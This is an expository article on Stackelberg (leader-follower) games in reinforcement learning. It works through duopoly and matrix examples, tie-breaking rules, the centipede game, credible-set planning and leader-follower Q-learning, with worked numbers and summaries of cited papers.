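# Stackelberg games in reinforcement learning: leader-follower decision-making with discrete and continuous actions

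## Leaders, followers and learning from reward

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a choice, and the other, the follower, sees that commitment and responds in its own interest. The game is named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who used it to model competition between firms in *Marktform und Gleichgewicht* (1934). Security planners adopted it much later. Kroer (2022), in *Lecture Note 16*, traces this work to patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, where the planner is the leader and the follower is an attacker who has had time to watch the patrols.

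Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided only by a numerical reward. When two agents learn in the same environment, they disturb each other's learning because the reward for one agent's action depends on what the other does. One way to handle this is to have them act in order. The leader learns to choose an action by anticipating the follower's response, and the follower learns to respond to the action it sees. Two cars merging, for example, can be treated as leader and follower. If each agent has only a few actions, a computer can compare every pair. A steering angle is continuous, so its possible values cannot all be listed, and much of the research is about ways around this.

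### Two firms, one market

Suppose two firms sell the same good and pay nothing to make it. They choose quantities $q_1$ and $q_2$, and the market price is $12 - q_1 - q_2$.

If they choose at the same time, each treats the other's quantity as fixed. Firm 1 earns $q_1(12 - q_1 - q_2)$. The derivative with respect to $q_1$ is $12 - 2q_1 - q_2$, which is zero at $q_1 = (12 - q_2)/2$. Firm 2's condition is the same with $q_1$ and $q_2$ swapped, and both conditions hold only at $q_1 = q_2 = 4$. The price is then 4 and each firm earns 16. Neither firm can gain by changing only its own quantity, which makes this a Nash equilibrium.

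Now let firm 1 commit first. Firm 2 does the same sum as before, except that it replies to a quantity it has seen, so $q_2 = (12 - q_1)/2$. That formula is firm 2's response function, and the quantity it yields for a particular $q_1$ is firm 2's best response. Firm 1 can put the formula into its own profit:

$$q_1\left(12 - q_1 - \frac{12 - q_1}{2}\right) = q_1\left(6 - \frac{q_1}{2}\right).$$

The derivative is $6 - q_1$, so firm 1 makes 6 units and firm 2 responds with 3. The price falls to 3, and firm 1 earns a profit of 18 while firm 2 earns 9. A Stackelberg equilibrium consists of the leader's best commitment, given that the follower will best respond, and the follower's best response to it.

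The leader gains only because the follower responds. Suppose both firms produce 4 units and firm 1 starts to add output. If firm 2 kept its output fixed, firm 1's profit would at first change at a rate of zero, because 4 is its best quantity against 4. But firm 2 cuts its output by half a unit for each unit firm 1 adds, and each unit cut raises the price by one, which earns firm 1 an extra 4 on its 4 units. Firm 1's profit therefore rises at a rate of 2 per unit added. This rate is the total derivative, which includes the effect of the follower's response as well as the leader's own change.

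*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) gives two conditions for the Stackelberg model. The leader cannot go back on its commitment, and the follower sees that commitment before moving. The duopoly shows why the first condition matters. Once firm 2 has settled on 3 units, firm 1 would earn 20.25 instead of 18 by cutting its output to 4.5 units. If firm 2 suspected that firm 1 could do this, it would not settle on 3.

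### Committing to a mixture

In the duopoly the leader commits to a single number, but a leader can sometimes do better by committing to a lottery over its actions. In the game below, the leader chooses a row and the follower chooses a column. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first and the follower's second. The follower earns 1 for matching the leader's row and 0 otherwise.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
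|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Row 2** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

This is a general-sum game, meaning the players' payoffs need not be opposed or identical. Row 1 gives the leader a payoff one higher than row 2, whatever the follower does. If both move at once, the leader plays row 1, the follower chooses the matching column, and the leader gets 2. This is the only Nash equilibrium.

A leader who can commit to row 2 gets 3, because the follower then responds with column 2. Announcing row 2 without committing to it would not work, because the follower knows the leader would want to switch back to row 1 and collect 4.

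Now let the leader commit to playing row 1 with probability $p$. The follower sees $p$ but not which row is played. The follower earns $p$ on average from column 1 and $1 - p$ from column 2, so it picks column 2 whenever $p$ is below one half. The leader's average payoff is then $4p + 3(1 - p) = 3 + p$, so the leader wants the largest $p$ at which the follower still picks column 2. At $p = 1/2$, the leader's average payoff is 3.5.

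Garrido-Merchán (2026) works through this same matrix in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* and concludes that a leader with only deterministic policies captures none of the gain from commitment. This is a mistake, because committing to row 2 raises the leader's payoff from 2 to 3, which is two thirds of the gain. Conitzer uses the same game with every leader payoff lower by one, so pure commitment raises the leader's payoff from 1 to 2, and a mixed commitment raises it to 2.5.

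The mixture works only because the follower cannot see its outcome before responding. If the leader tossed a coin, showed the result and then committed to the row it indicated, the follower would choose the best response to that row each time. The leader would get 2 or 3 with equal probability, an average of 2.5. As Conitzer points out, randomising over which action to commit to can never beat committing to the best single action.

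In a finite game the leader's best mixture is easy to compute because the follower's actions can be listed. For each follower action, the method finds the leader's best mixture among those to which that action is a best response, then keeps the best result overall. Here column 1 is a best response when $p \ge 1/2$, and the leader's best payoff is then 2, at $p = 1$. Column 2 is a best response when $p \le 1/2$, and the leader's best payoff is then 3.5. Kroer shows that each of these searches is a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, which computers solve quickly. Conitzer contrasts this with the cruder method of searching a grid of leader mixtures, where the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of leader actions.

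### Ties and the jump in the leader's payoff

At $p = 1/2$ the follower earns 0.5 from either column. The leader does not share its indifference:

- for $p$ below 1/2 the follower picks column 2 and the leader earns $3 + p$;
- for $p$ above 1/2 the follower picks column 1 and the leader earns $2p + (1 - p) = 1 + p$.

The leader's payoff rises toward 3.5 as $p$ approaches 1/2 from below, then drops to 1.5 just past 1/2. The best commitment is at $p = 1/2$, where the follower is indifferent. Whether the leader gets 3.5 there depends on which action the follower chooses, so the definition of equilibrium needs a rule for ties.

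The usual rule is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, in which an indifferent follower picks the reply the leader prefers, whereas in a weak Stackelberg equilibrium it picks the reply that is worst for the leader. Under the weak rule this game has no best commitment, because the leader earns 3.49 at $p = 0.49$ and 3.499 at $p = 0.499$, but only 1.5 at $p = 0.5$. Kroer notes that a strong equilibrium always exists in a finite game while a weak one may not, and calls this a major advantage of the strong version.

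The rule for ties matters more in Kroer's own example, an inspection game. An inspector chooses whether to inspect, and the other party chooses whether to cheat. The other party gains 1 by cheating without being inspected, loses 9 by cheating when inspected, and gets 0 by being honest. The inspector loses 1 by inspecting an honest party, 10 if cheating goes unseen, and 6 if it is caught. With simultaneous moves, the inspector inspects one time in ten, the other party cheats one time in five, and the inspector averages −2. Under commitment, the inspector still inspects one time in ten and the other party is still indifferent, but the strong rule has it choose honesty, which raises the inspector's average to −0.1. All of the improvement comes from how the follower breaks the tie.

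A real inspector need not count on that in this game, because inspecting slightly more than one time in ten makes honesty strictly better for the follower and barely lowers the inspector's payoff. The same is true in many other games. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, showed that the payoffs a leader can get in equilibrium form an interval, and that this interval shrinks to one value in generic games, which are games without special coincidences among the payoffs. The generous and the hostile rule then give the leader the same payoff in the limit. An exception is a follower whose payoff never varies, since no adjustment can make it strictly prefer one action.

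A leader who can commit to mixtures also never does worse by going first. In Kroer's proof, the leader commits to its part of the Nash equilibrium that is best for it. The follower's part is among the best responses, so under the strong rule the leader gets that payoff or a better one. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) extended the comparison to correlated equilibria, in which a trusted signal coordinates the players. The guarantee fails without mixtures, for example in rock-paper-scissors, where a follower who sees the leader's move can always beat it.

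The leader's optimal commitment can be fragile even if the game's value is not. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) fixed the follower's payoffs in a finite game and drew the leader's at random from a continuous distribution. With probability one, the leader's best commitment is unique, and it is either a single action or a mixture at which the follower has another best response that hurts the leader. The drop in the leader's payoff in the small matrix is therefore typical of games where the leader gains by randomising. They also bound how often this drop is small. When the leader's payoffs are drawn uniformly between $-W$ and $W$, the bound on the probability of a mixed optimum with a drop of $\Delta$ or less is proportional to $\Delta/W$.

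This matters more for learning than for economics, because a follower that learns has only estimates of its payoffs. At $p = 0.49$ its two columns are worth 0.49 and 0.51. If it estimates column 1 at 0.52, an error of 0.03, it switches columns and the leader's payoff falls from 3.49 to 1.49. Bulinski and colleagues recommend planning for a follower that may choose any reply within some $\delta$ of its best. In the matrix game, the leader can do this by keeping $p$ just below $(1 - \delta)/2$, which lowers its payoff by only about $\delta/2$, or 0.05 for $\delta = 0.1$.

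### States, returns and Q-learning

The games so far last one move. Reinforcement learning deals with long sequences of moves, and the standard model for a single agent is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$, and moves to a new state $s'$ with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a lottery over actions, for each state. The agent tries to maximise its expected discounted return,

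$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value.

The Q-function $Q(s, a)$ is the expected discounted return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and playing in some given way afterwards. Q-learning estimates this function for the best way of playing, from experience alone. After each step the agent moves its old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a new one:

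$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

Suppose the old estimate is 5, the reward is 1, the best action in the next state has an estimate of 10, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The bracket comes to $1 + 9 = 10$, and the estimate moves from 5 to 5.5. The agent needs no model of how the environment works, but it has to find the maximum over $a'$, which it does by going through the list of actions.

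A Markov game, also known as a stochastic game, has two or more players instead of one agent. Dibangoye, Le Marre and colleagues (2025), in *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games*, define the leader-follower version by a set of states, a set of actions for each player, transition probabilities that depend on the state and both actions, a reward function for each player, a starting state and a discount factor $\gamma$. The game has no last move, but discounting puts a known limit on the error from planning only a fixed number of steps ahead. With rewards no larger than 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, their bound implies that everything after step 66 changes a player's return by at most 0.01.

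Each player $i$ now has its own Q-function, $Q_i(s, a_1, a_2)$, which depends on both players' actions. The usual Q-learning update no longer works, because a player cannot maximize over its own next action without some assumption about what the other player will do. The update must therefore replace the maximum with the value of an equilibrium in the next state. Q-learning with a leader and a follower uses the Stackelberg equilibrium.

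### Actors and critics

When an agent cannot list its actions, it cannot compare them all to find the maximum. Actor-critic methods instead use two neural networks. The critic estimates the return of an action. The agent trains it much as in Q-learning, but uses the actor's choice in the next state instead of the maximum. The actor takes the state as input and outputs an action, such as a steering angle of 3.2 degrees. Training shifts this output slightly in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. With two players, each has its own pair of networks. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Bilevel Optimization in Autonomous Driving* (Zheng and Gu, 2024) gives each critic both players' actions as input, since both affect the return.

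Comparing every action on a list finds the best one, but following the payoff's slope uphill may only reach a minor peak, and the slope doesn't show where the payoff will suddenly drop. In the matrix game, the leader's payoff drops at $p = 1/2$ but rises with $p$ at the same rate on both sides of that point. Against a follower who always replies perfectly, a leader that starts at $p = 0.3$ and follows the slope continues past the drop until it reaches $p = 1$. There it earns 2, the Nash payoff, and loses the whole benefit of commitment. The same procedure works well in the duopoly because the follower's reply changes smoothly with the leader's quantity.

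### Limits on cost

Safety enters most of this work through a second running total. In a constrained Markov decision process each step produces a cost $c$ as well as a reward, perhaps 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The agent maximises its expected discounted return subject to a ceiling on its expected discounted cost:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \gamma^2 c_2 + \dots\right] \le d.$$

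A second critic, the cost critic, estimates this sum the same way the ordinary critic estimates return. A common way to enforce the limit is to subtract a penalty proportional to the excess cost from the return, and to keep raising the penalty rate while the agent exceeds the limit. Zheng and Gu describe this technique, called Lagrange relaxation, as one of the established methods for single agents.

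The word "safe" in this literature usually refers to a ceiling of this kind, which is weaker than it sounds because it applies to an average. With a ceiling of $d = 0.1$, a policy that crashes on its first step in one run out of twenty has an expected cost of 0.05 from those crashes and so meets the ceiling. Discounting also shrinks harm that comes late. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a collision on step 20 adds only 0.12 to the total. A designer who wants a ceiling to rule out nearly all crashes has to choose $d$ and $\gamma$ accordingly.

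### What the follower gets to see

In a game with many steps, "the leader commits first" can mean two things. Under action commitment, the leader picks one action in each state, and the follower sees that action before replying. In Zheng and Gu's driving agents, for example, the follower's network takes the leader's current action as an input. Under policy commitment, the leader fixes its entire policy, including any randomization, before play begins, and the follower picks the policy that does best against it. Dibangoye and colleagues' model uses policy commitment, with both players seeing the current state and neither seeing the other's actions.

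In the matrix game, the leader can get at most 3 with action commitment, because the follower sees the row itself, but gets 3.5 with policy commitment, where the follower sees only the probabilities.

Committing to a policy differs from committing to one action at a time in two ways. The first arises only when the leader's policy is randomised, because a follower who knows a deterministic policy can work out the leader's action in every state and learns nothing more by seeing it. The second is that a leader who commits to a policy also binds itself in states that have not come up yet. It can promise to act generously ten steps from now, and the follower can rely on that promise today. A leader who commits one action at a time cannot make that promise, because at the tenth step it will choose whatever is best for it then.

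The follower's task is harder when the leader commits to a policy rather than an action. The follower can see an action directly, but a policy is a rule covering every state, and a learning agent normally learns about it only by playing against it many times while it stays fixed.

### One optimisation inside another

Write $J_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ and $J_2(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ for the expected discounted returns of leader and follower when they use policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. The leader's problem is

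$$\max_{\pi_1} \; J_1(\pi_1, \pi_2^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_2^* \in \arg\max_{\pi_2} \; J_2(\pi_1, \pi_2).$$

The follower's maximisation is nested inside the leader's, so each candidate $\pi_1$ requires solving the inner problem again. This is a bilevel optimisation problem. The formula does not specify which policy the follower picks when several are optimal, and the strong rule lets the leader choose among them.

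Garrido-Merchán reads the formula as two nested training loops. The inner loop trains the follower until it stops improving against the current leader. The outer loop then changes the leader slightly, and the inner loop runs again. If both players instead learn at the same speed, each treating the other as fixed, they play the simultaneous game, which has a different solution. In the duopoly, two firms that each keep adjusting output to raise profit against the other's current output will settle at 4 and 4. A firm that waits for its rival to finish adjusting before judging each change of its own will reach 6. The nested version takes more computation because a single step for the leader may require a full training run of the follower.

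Zheng and Gu add a limit on each player's expected discounted cost, written $G_1$ for the leader and $G_2$ for the follower. The leader must keep $G_1(\pi_1, \pi_2^*) \le d_1$, and the follower may choose only policies with $G_2(\pi_1, \pi_2) \le d_2$. These limits make the players more dependent on each other than the rewards alone did. The leader's safety depends on the follower's response, which the leader does not control, and the follower's set of permitted policies depends on what the leader does. An aggressive leader could leave the follower with no permitted policy, in which case the inner problem has no solution and the leader has no response to anticipate.

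Zheng and Gu define this problem over whole policies, but their algorithms solve it one state at a time, with the follower responding to each of the leader's actions. In general-sum games, the two approaches can give different solutions, as they do in a four-move centipede game.

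## The centipede game: why a leader cannot plan one state at a time

In the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981, two players take turns. On each turn, a player either takes, which ends the game, or continues, which passes the move to the other player. Dibangoye and colleagues use a four-move version in which the leader moves in states $s_1$ and $s_3$ and the follower in $s_2$ and $s_4$.

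| Who takes, and where | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Leader at $s_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| Follower at $s_2$ | 0 | 2 |
| Leader at $s_3$ | 3 | 1 |
| Follower at $s_4$ | 2 | 4 |

A fifth outcome occurs if nobody ever takes, but we ignore it below because the follower does at least as well by taking at $s_4$.

Backward induction solves the game from the last move to the first. At $s_4$ the follower takes and gets 4. At $s_3$ the leader can take 3 or continue and end up with 2, so it takes. At $s_2$ the follower can take 2 or continue and end up with 1, so it takes. At $s_1$ the leader can take 1 or continue and end up with 0, so it takes. The game therefore ends on its first move, with a payoff of 1 for the leader and 0 for the follower.

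A leader who can commit to a whole policy does better. If it promises to continue at both $s_1$ and $s_3$, the follower can continue at $s_2$ and collect 4 at $s_4$ instead of taking 2 at $s_2$. The leader then gets 2, so both players gain. The promise has to be binding, because once play reaches $s_3$ the leader would rather take 3.

The leader can do even better by randomizing. Suppose it commits to taking at $s_3$ with probability $q$. If the follower continues at $s_2$, it expects $q + 4(1-q) = 4 - 3q$, which is at least 2 as long as $q \le 2/3$. The leader expects $3q + 2(1-q) = 2 + q$, so it chooses $q = 2/3$ and gets an expected 2.67. Dibangoye and colleagues compute the same value for four moves, although their discussion of the game does not go beyond the deterministic promise worth 2.

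### Where the recursion breaks

Planning for a single agent relies on the Bellman recursion, which defines the value of a state as the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state. It works because the best action in a state does not depend on how the agent got there. In the centipede game, the leader's choice at $s_3$ also affects the follower's earlier move at $s_2$, and a calculation that starts at $s_3$ omits that effect.

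Proposition 2.1 of Dibangoye and colleagues makes this precise for leader policies that depend only on the current state and the stage of the game. Suppose the leader revises such a policy at one stage. In each state, it makes the choice that maximises its expected return from there on, among those that still give the follower the value it already expected in that state. The resulting policy may not be a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, even when the revision changes nothing.

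The proof starts with a leader who takes at both $s_1$ and $s_3$. At $s_3$, taking earns 3 and continuing earns 2, so the leader keeps its choice. At $s_1$, taking earns 1 and continuing earns 0, because the follower would take at $s_2$. Changing either choice alone doesn't help, but changing both raises the leader's return from 1 to 2. Changing only the choice at $s_3$ would not lower the return from the start of the game, because play never reaches $s_3$ under the old policy. The procedure rejects this change because it measures returns from $s_3$, where continuing earns 1 less than taking.

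The procedure fails even though it uses the follower's true long-run values. Some methods simplify further by assuming a myopic follower, which considers only its immediate reward. The paper describes this approach as even less reliable.

They give two reasons for the failure. First, the leader faces several objectives at once, because an action that is best against one follower response can be poor against another. In the centipede game, continuing at $s_3$ lowers the leader's return from there by 1 and raises the follower's by 3. A table of the leader's values includes the loss but not the follower's gain, which makes the promise to continue worthwhile. Second, the current state may not tell the follower enough, because what the leader's action means for the follower can depend on the history of play. The centipede game cannot show this second problem, because each state can be reached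 in only one way, so the follower can work out the full history from the state.

### When the leader needs a memory

A game with three states shows that a leader can gain from policies that depend on history. Vorobeychik and Singh had published a proof that some strong Stackelberg equilibrium always uses stationary policies, which depend only on the current state. *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games (Corrected Version)* (Vorobeychik and Singh, 2012) marks that theorem as false and presents the three-state game as a counterexample, crediting it to Vincent Conitzer.

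Play moves from state 1 to state 2 to state 3 whatever the players do, and nothing happens in state 3.

- In state 1 only the follower's action matters. Going left earns it a small amount $\varepsilon$ and costs the leader a large amount $M$, while going right gives both players 0.
- In state 2 only the leader's action matters. Going up costs the follower $M$ and going down costs it nothing. The leader gets 0 either way.

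A stationary leader acts the same way in state 2 whatever the follower did in state 1. The follower therefore has no reason to avoid going left, so it does, and the leader gets $-M$. Suppose the leader instead commits to going up if the follower went left and down otherwise. With little discounting, the follower would now lose almost $M$ by going left, so it goes right and the leader gets 0. Since $M$ can be arbitrarily large, there is no limit to how much a leader can lose by using only stationary policies.

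Vorobeychik and Singh found that their original proof wrongly used backward induction and wrongly assumed that one leader policy could be optimal from every state. The centipede game is a counterexample to that assumption. A leader who starts at $s_1$ should promise to continue at $s_3$ at least a third of the time, but a leader who starts at $s_3$ should take.

Stationary policies do suffice in some games. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, strong Stackelberg and Nash equilibria coincide. In a team game, both players have the same rewards and discount factor, so a planner can treat them as one agent who chooses both actions. The problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process, which has an optimal deterministic stationary policy, and each player follows its part of that policy.

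For other games, Vorobeychik and Singh still compute stationary policies, because a fully general policy may have no finite description. A stationary leader policy also simplifies the follower's problem to an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the follower has a deterministic stationary best response.

### Planning over everything the follower might have done

Dibangoye and colleagues restore the recursion by changing what counts as a state. They begin with the occupancy state, which is a probability distribution over the current state of the game and each player's private history (the states it has seen and the actions it has taken). The rules by which both players have chosen their actions up to a given stage determine this distribution, and one can calculate each player's expected return so far from it.

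While planning, the leader knows its own rules but not the follower's. It therefore plans with a credible set, which contains the occupancy states produced by every possible sequence of follower rules. When the leader adds a rule for the next stage, each occupancy state in the set branches according to what the follower might do, and the branches form the next credible set. This step involves no chance, even in a random game, because the occupancy states already include the probabilities.

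The leader receives no reward until its policy is complete, since only then is it clear which response is best for the follower. At the end, the planner finds the members of the set with the highest follower return and, among those, gives the leader the one it likes best. In the centipede game with a deterministic leader, this amounts to comparing three plans:

| Leader's plan | Payoffs the follower can choose between (leader, follower) | Leader's return |
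|---|---|---|
| Take at $s_1$ | (1, 0) only | 1 |
| Continue at $s_1$, take at $s_3$ | (0, 2) or (3, 1) | 0 |
| Continue at both | (0, 2) or (2, 4) | 2 |

The outcome (0, 2), in which the follower takes at $s_2$, is still in the set when the leader chooses its action at $s_3$. The planner can therefore account for the fact that the follower would take at $s_2$ if the leader were going to take at $s_3$.

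Credible sets grow quickly, so the method prunes them. When two occupancy states give the same probabilities for the current state of the game, it drops one if the other has given both players at least as much so far. The proof that this is safe assumes a leader whose policy depends only on the current state and stage. The two occupancy states then have the same future and differ only in past returns. A leader who reacts to history could treat them differently.

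The result is a Markov decision process with a single agent, the leader, whose states are credible sets. The authors prove that every leader policy keeps its value in the new model, that equilibria correspond, and that neither player gains information. If $T(c, \delta)$ is the credible set that follows $c$ when the leader uses rule $\delta$, the recursion is

$$v_t(c) = \max_{\delta} \; v_{t+1}\big(T(c, \delta)\big).$$

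This has the form of an ordinary Bellman equation, but each state is a set of probability distributions, and a leader who can randomise can reach infinitely many such sets.

### How hard the problem is

Reformulating the problem is unlikely to make it easy in general. Dibangoye and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a leader with a deterministic, memoryless policy can reach a given return in equilibrium. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem quickly, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

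The proof starts from Hamiltonian cycles, which visit every node of a network once and return to the start. Let an agent move around the network with a discount factor of 1/2, earning 1 each time it leaves the starting node. A deterministic memoryless policy that returns to the start repeats a loop of some length $n$ and earns $1/(1 - 2^{-n})$. A Hamiltonian cycle therefore exists exactly when such a policy can earn $v$, the amount for a loop through all the nodes. If each step also carries a cost equal to its reward, earning exactly $v$ means earning at least $v$ at a cost of at most $v$, which makes the problem a constrained Markov decision process.

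The last step encodes the constraint in a follower's payoff. Suppose the agent must earn at least $R$ at a cost of at most $\nu$. In the new game, the follower first accepts or refuses. If it refuses, it gets 0 and the leader gets $R - 1$. If it accepts, the leader plays the decision process alone, and the follower's total payoff is $\nu$ minus the cost. The follower accepts only if the cost is at most $\nu$, and it breaks ties in the leader's favor. The leader can therefore reach $R$ only with a policy that satisfies the constraint.

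The follower in this construction makes a single yes-or-no choice. The difficulty comes from requiring the leader's policy to be deterministic and memoryless, since linear programming solves constrained Markov decision processes when the policy may randomise. More broadly, finding a strong Stackelberg equilibrium of a stochastic game is NP-hard for any positive discount factor the players share. Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues showed this in *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games*, according to *Stationary Strong Stackelberg Equilibrium in Discounted Stochastic Games* (Bucarey, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2019).

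### The approximate planner and its results

Dibangoye and colleagues therefore approximate the solution with point-based value iteration, a method from planning under uncertainty. Their planner samples leader rules and follower responses to build a limited collection of credible sets, skipping occupancy states that are too close to ones it already has. It then works backwards through the collection. At each set, it finds the leader's best rule given the follower's responses by solving a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. It discards sets and value estimates that add little, then repeats the process.

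The sampling relies on a theorem that the leader's optimal value changes only slightly between similar credible sets. The centipede game is a counterexample. At $q = 2/3$ the follower expects 2 whether it takes at $s_2$ or continues, and the leader gets 2.67. At $q = 0.67$ the follower expects only 1.99 from continuing, so it takes at $s_2$, and the leader gets 0. The two credible sets are nearly identical, but the leader's value drops by 2.67. The proof assumes that a small change in the set barely changes the follower's best options, which is false near a tie. The bound on how far the planner can fall short of the optimum uses this continuity, so it needs another argument or a restriction that excludes near-ties.

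They tested the planner on five games, with a limit of ten minutes per run. One version lets the leader's policy depend on history, and the other only on the current state and stage. The baselines include backward induction with the follower's long-run values and the same method with a myopic follower. Besides the centipede game, the tests used:

- Match, based on Conitzer's counterexample, with states that record what the follower did;
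- Dec-Tiger, in which two players choose doors and must avoid the one with a tiger behind it;
- MABC, in which players share a broadcast channel and earn a reward only when exactly one of them transmits;
- Patrolling, a zero-sum game between a defender and an attacker moving among targets.

The table gives the leader's computed return over six stages, with run times in seconds in brackets.

| Game | Backward induction | Myopic follower | Planner with state only | Planner with history |
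|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 1 (0.17) | 1 (0.13) | 4.67 (0.11) | 4.67 (3.68) |
| Match | −2000 (0.03) | −2000 (0.03) | −2000 (0.03) | 0 (0.03) |
| Dec-Tiger | 120 (0.20) | 120 (0.10) | 120 (0.30) | 120 (0.45) |
| MABC | 5.93 (0.09) | 5.93 (0.08) | 5.93 (0.59) | 5.93 (208.6) |
| Patrolling | 0 (0.14) | 0 (0.26) | 0 (4.0) | 0 (66.23) |

The centipede and Match results show that a leader can lose return either by planning one state at a time or by ignoring history. In the centipede game, planning over credible sets raises the leader's return from 1 to 4.67, and adding memory does not raise it further. In Match, the leader needs memory to deter the follower, so the state-only planner does no better than backward induction. Its loss grows to 5000 over fifteen stages, while the planner with history still gets 0. In the cooperative and zero-sum games, all four methods reach the same return,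 so the extra computation does not help. On MABC, the planner with history takes more than 2000 times as long as backward induction to reach the same return.

Two other baselines treat each complete policy as one move in a single large game, which they solve by linear or mixed-integer programming. Neither finished three stages in any of the five games, because the number of policies grows too quickly. In the centipede benchmark, each player has $2^{5}$ deterministic policies over two stages and $2^{73}$ over three.

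In the eight-move centipede game, the planner with history computes a return of 7 for the leader, while the state-only planner computes 6.67. Memory cannot explain the difference, because the state already reveals the history. If the payoffs keep growing in the same pattern, the leader's last promise is again to take with probability 2/3, and the true optimum is 6.67. The planner with history probably overestimates because its sample misses some of the follower's better responses. Dibangoye and colleagues report overestimates of this kind for Patrolling in their sensitivity tests, but not for the centipede game.

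### What state-by-state methods compute

A method that plans one state at a time still computes something well defined. As Bucarey and colleagues describe it, the method starts with guesses for both players' values in every state, then repeats one step. In each state, the step treats the current move as a one-shot Stackelberg game whose payoffs are the immediate rewards plus the discounted values of the next states. It solves that game and records the new values. A pair of stationary policies that this step reproduces is a fixed point equilibrium.

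In the centipede game, the fixed point equilibrium is to take at every state, which gives the leader a payoff of 1. This solution is correct only if the leader cannot commit to its later moves.

Bucarey and colleagues compare the fixed point equilibrium with the stationary strong Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a single stationary leader policy must be best from every starting state. The centipede game has no stationary strong Stackelberg equilibrium, because the best choice at $s_3$ depends on where play begins. They also give a family of examples in which, depending on the parameters, one of the two equilibria fails to exist or both exist and differ. In another example, a fixed point equilibrium exists, but value iteration, which repeats the step above, does not necessarily converge to it.

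The two concepts coincide, and value iteration works, when the follower can respond optimally by looking only at immediate rewards. One such case is when the leader alone controls how the state changes, because the follower's action then has no effect on its future rewards. In the centipede game, the follower decides at $s_2$ whether the game continues, so the leader's promise matters. Value iteration also works in zero-sum games. *Zero-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games* (2022) shows that these games have stationary equilibria in which the leader's policy is best from every state.

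In all of these definitions, the follower replies without seeing the leader's action. The equivalent under action commitment is the strong sequential Stackelberg equilibrium, which Bucarey and colleagues credit to Breton and co-authors. The distinction makes no difference in the centipede game because the players never move in the same state, so the leader again gets 1. Q-learning that commits to one action at a time searches for this kind of equilibrium.

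## Q-learning with a leader and a follower

Ville Könönen of Helsinki University of Technology published a Q-learning method for a leader and a follower in 2004, called asymmetric Q-learning. Könönen's *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in Markov Games* (2005) restates the method and extends it to three or more agents. The method keeps one table of Q-values for the leader and one for the follower, each with an entry for every state and every pair of actions. In each state, it uses the two tables' entries for that state as the payoffs of a one-move game with action commitment.

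In *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games*, Jeong and Lee (2026) test their theory on a game small enough to follow by hand. It has a single state that play always returns to, and a discount factor of 0.8. Each cell of the reward table gives the leader's reward first and the follower's second.

| | Follower plays 1 | Follower plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays 1** | 0.8, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.9 |
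| **Leader plays 2** | 0.5, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.1 |

If the leader plays action 1, the follower responds with its action 2, and if the leader plays action 2, the follower responds with its action 1. The leader therefore gets 0.2 from action 1 and 0.5 from action 2, so it picks action 2.

### Two tables, two updates

Write $b(s, a_1)$ for the follower's reply to action $a_1$ in state $s$, and $\ell(s)$ for the action the leader picks when it anticipates that reply:

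$$b(s,a_1) = \arg\max_{a_2} Q_2(s,a_1,a_2), \qquad \ell(s) = \arg\max_{a_1} Q_1\big(s,a_1,b(s,a_1)\big).$$

After each step of play, Könönen's method takes each table's entry for the actions just played and moves it a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a new estimate. The leader's new estimate is

$$r_1 + \gamma \max_{a_1'} Q_1\big(s',a_1',b(s',a_1')\big),$$

and the follower's is

$$r_2 + \gamma \max_{a_2'} Q_2\big(s',\ell(s'),a_2'\big).$$

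Leader-follower Q-learning differs from ordinary Q-learning only in the maximisation step. The leader maximises its Q-value over its own actions, with the follower's reply to each one substituted in, and the follower maximises its Q-value over its replies to the action it expects from the leader.

Jeong and Lee study a version without sampling, called Q-value iteration. It assumes that the rewards and transition probabilities are known, sets $\alpha = 1$ and updates every entry at once. Suppose both tables start equal to the rewards. The leader picks action 2 and the follower replies with 1, so the next state is worth 0.5 to the leader and 0.8 to the follower. The update discounts these values to 0.4 and 0.64 and adds them to every leader and follower reward, respectively.

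| Leader's action, follower's action | $Q_1$ at start | $Q_1$ after one update | $Q_1$ in the limit | $Q_2$ at start | $Q_2$ after one update | $Q_2$ in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 0.94 | 3.5 |
| 1, 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 1.54 | 4.1 |
| 2, 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.44 | 4.0 |
| 2, 2 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 3.3 |

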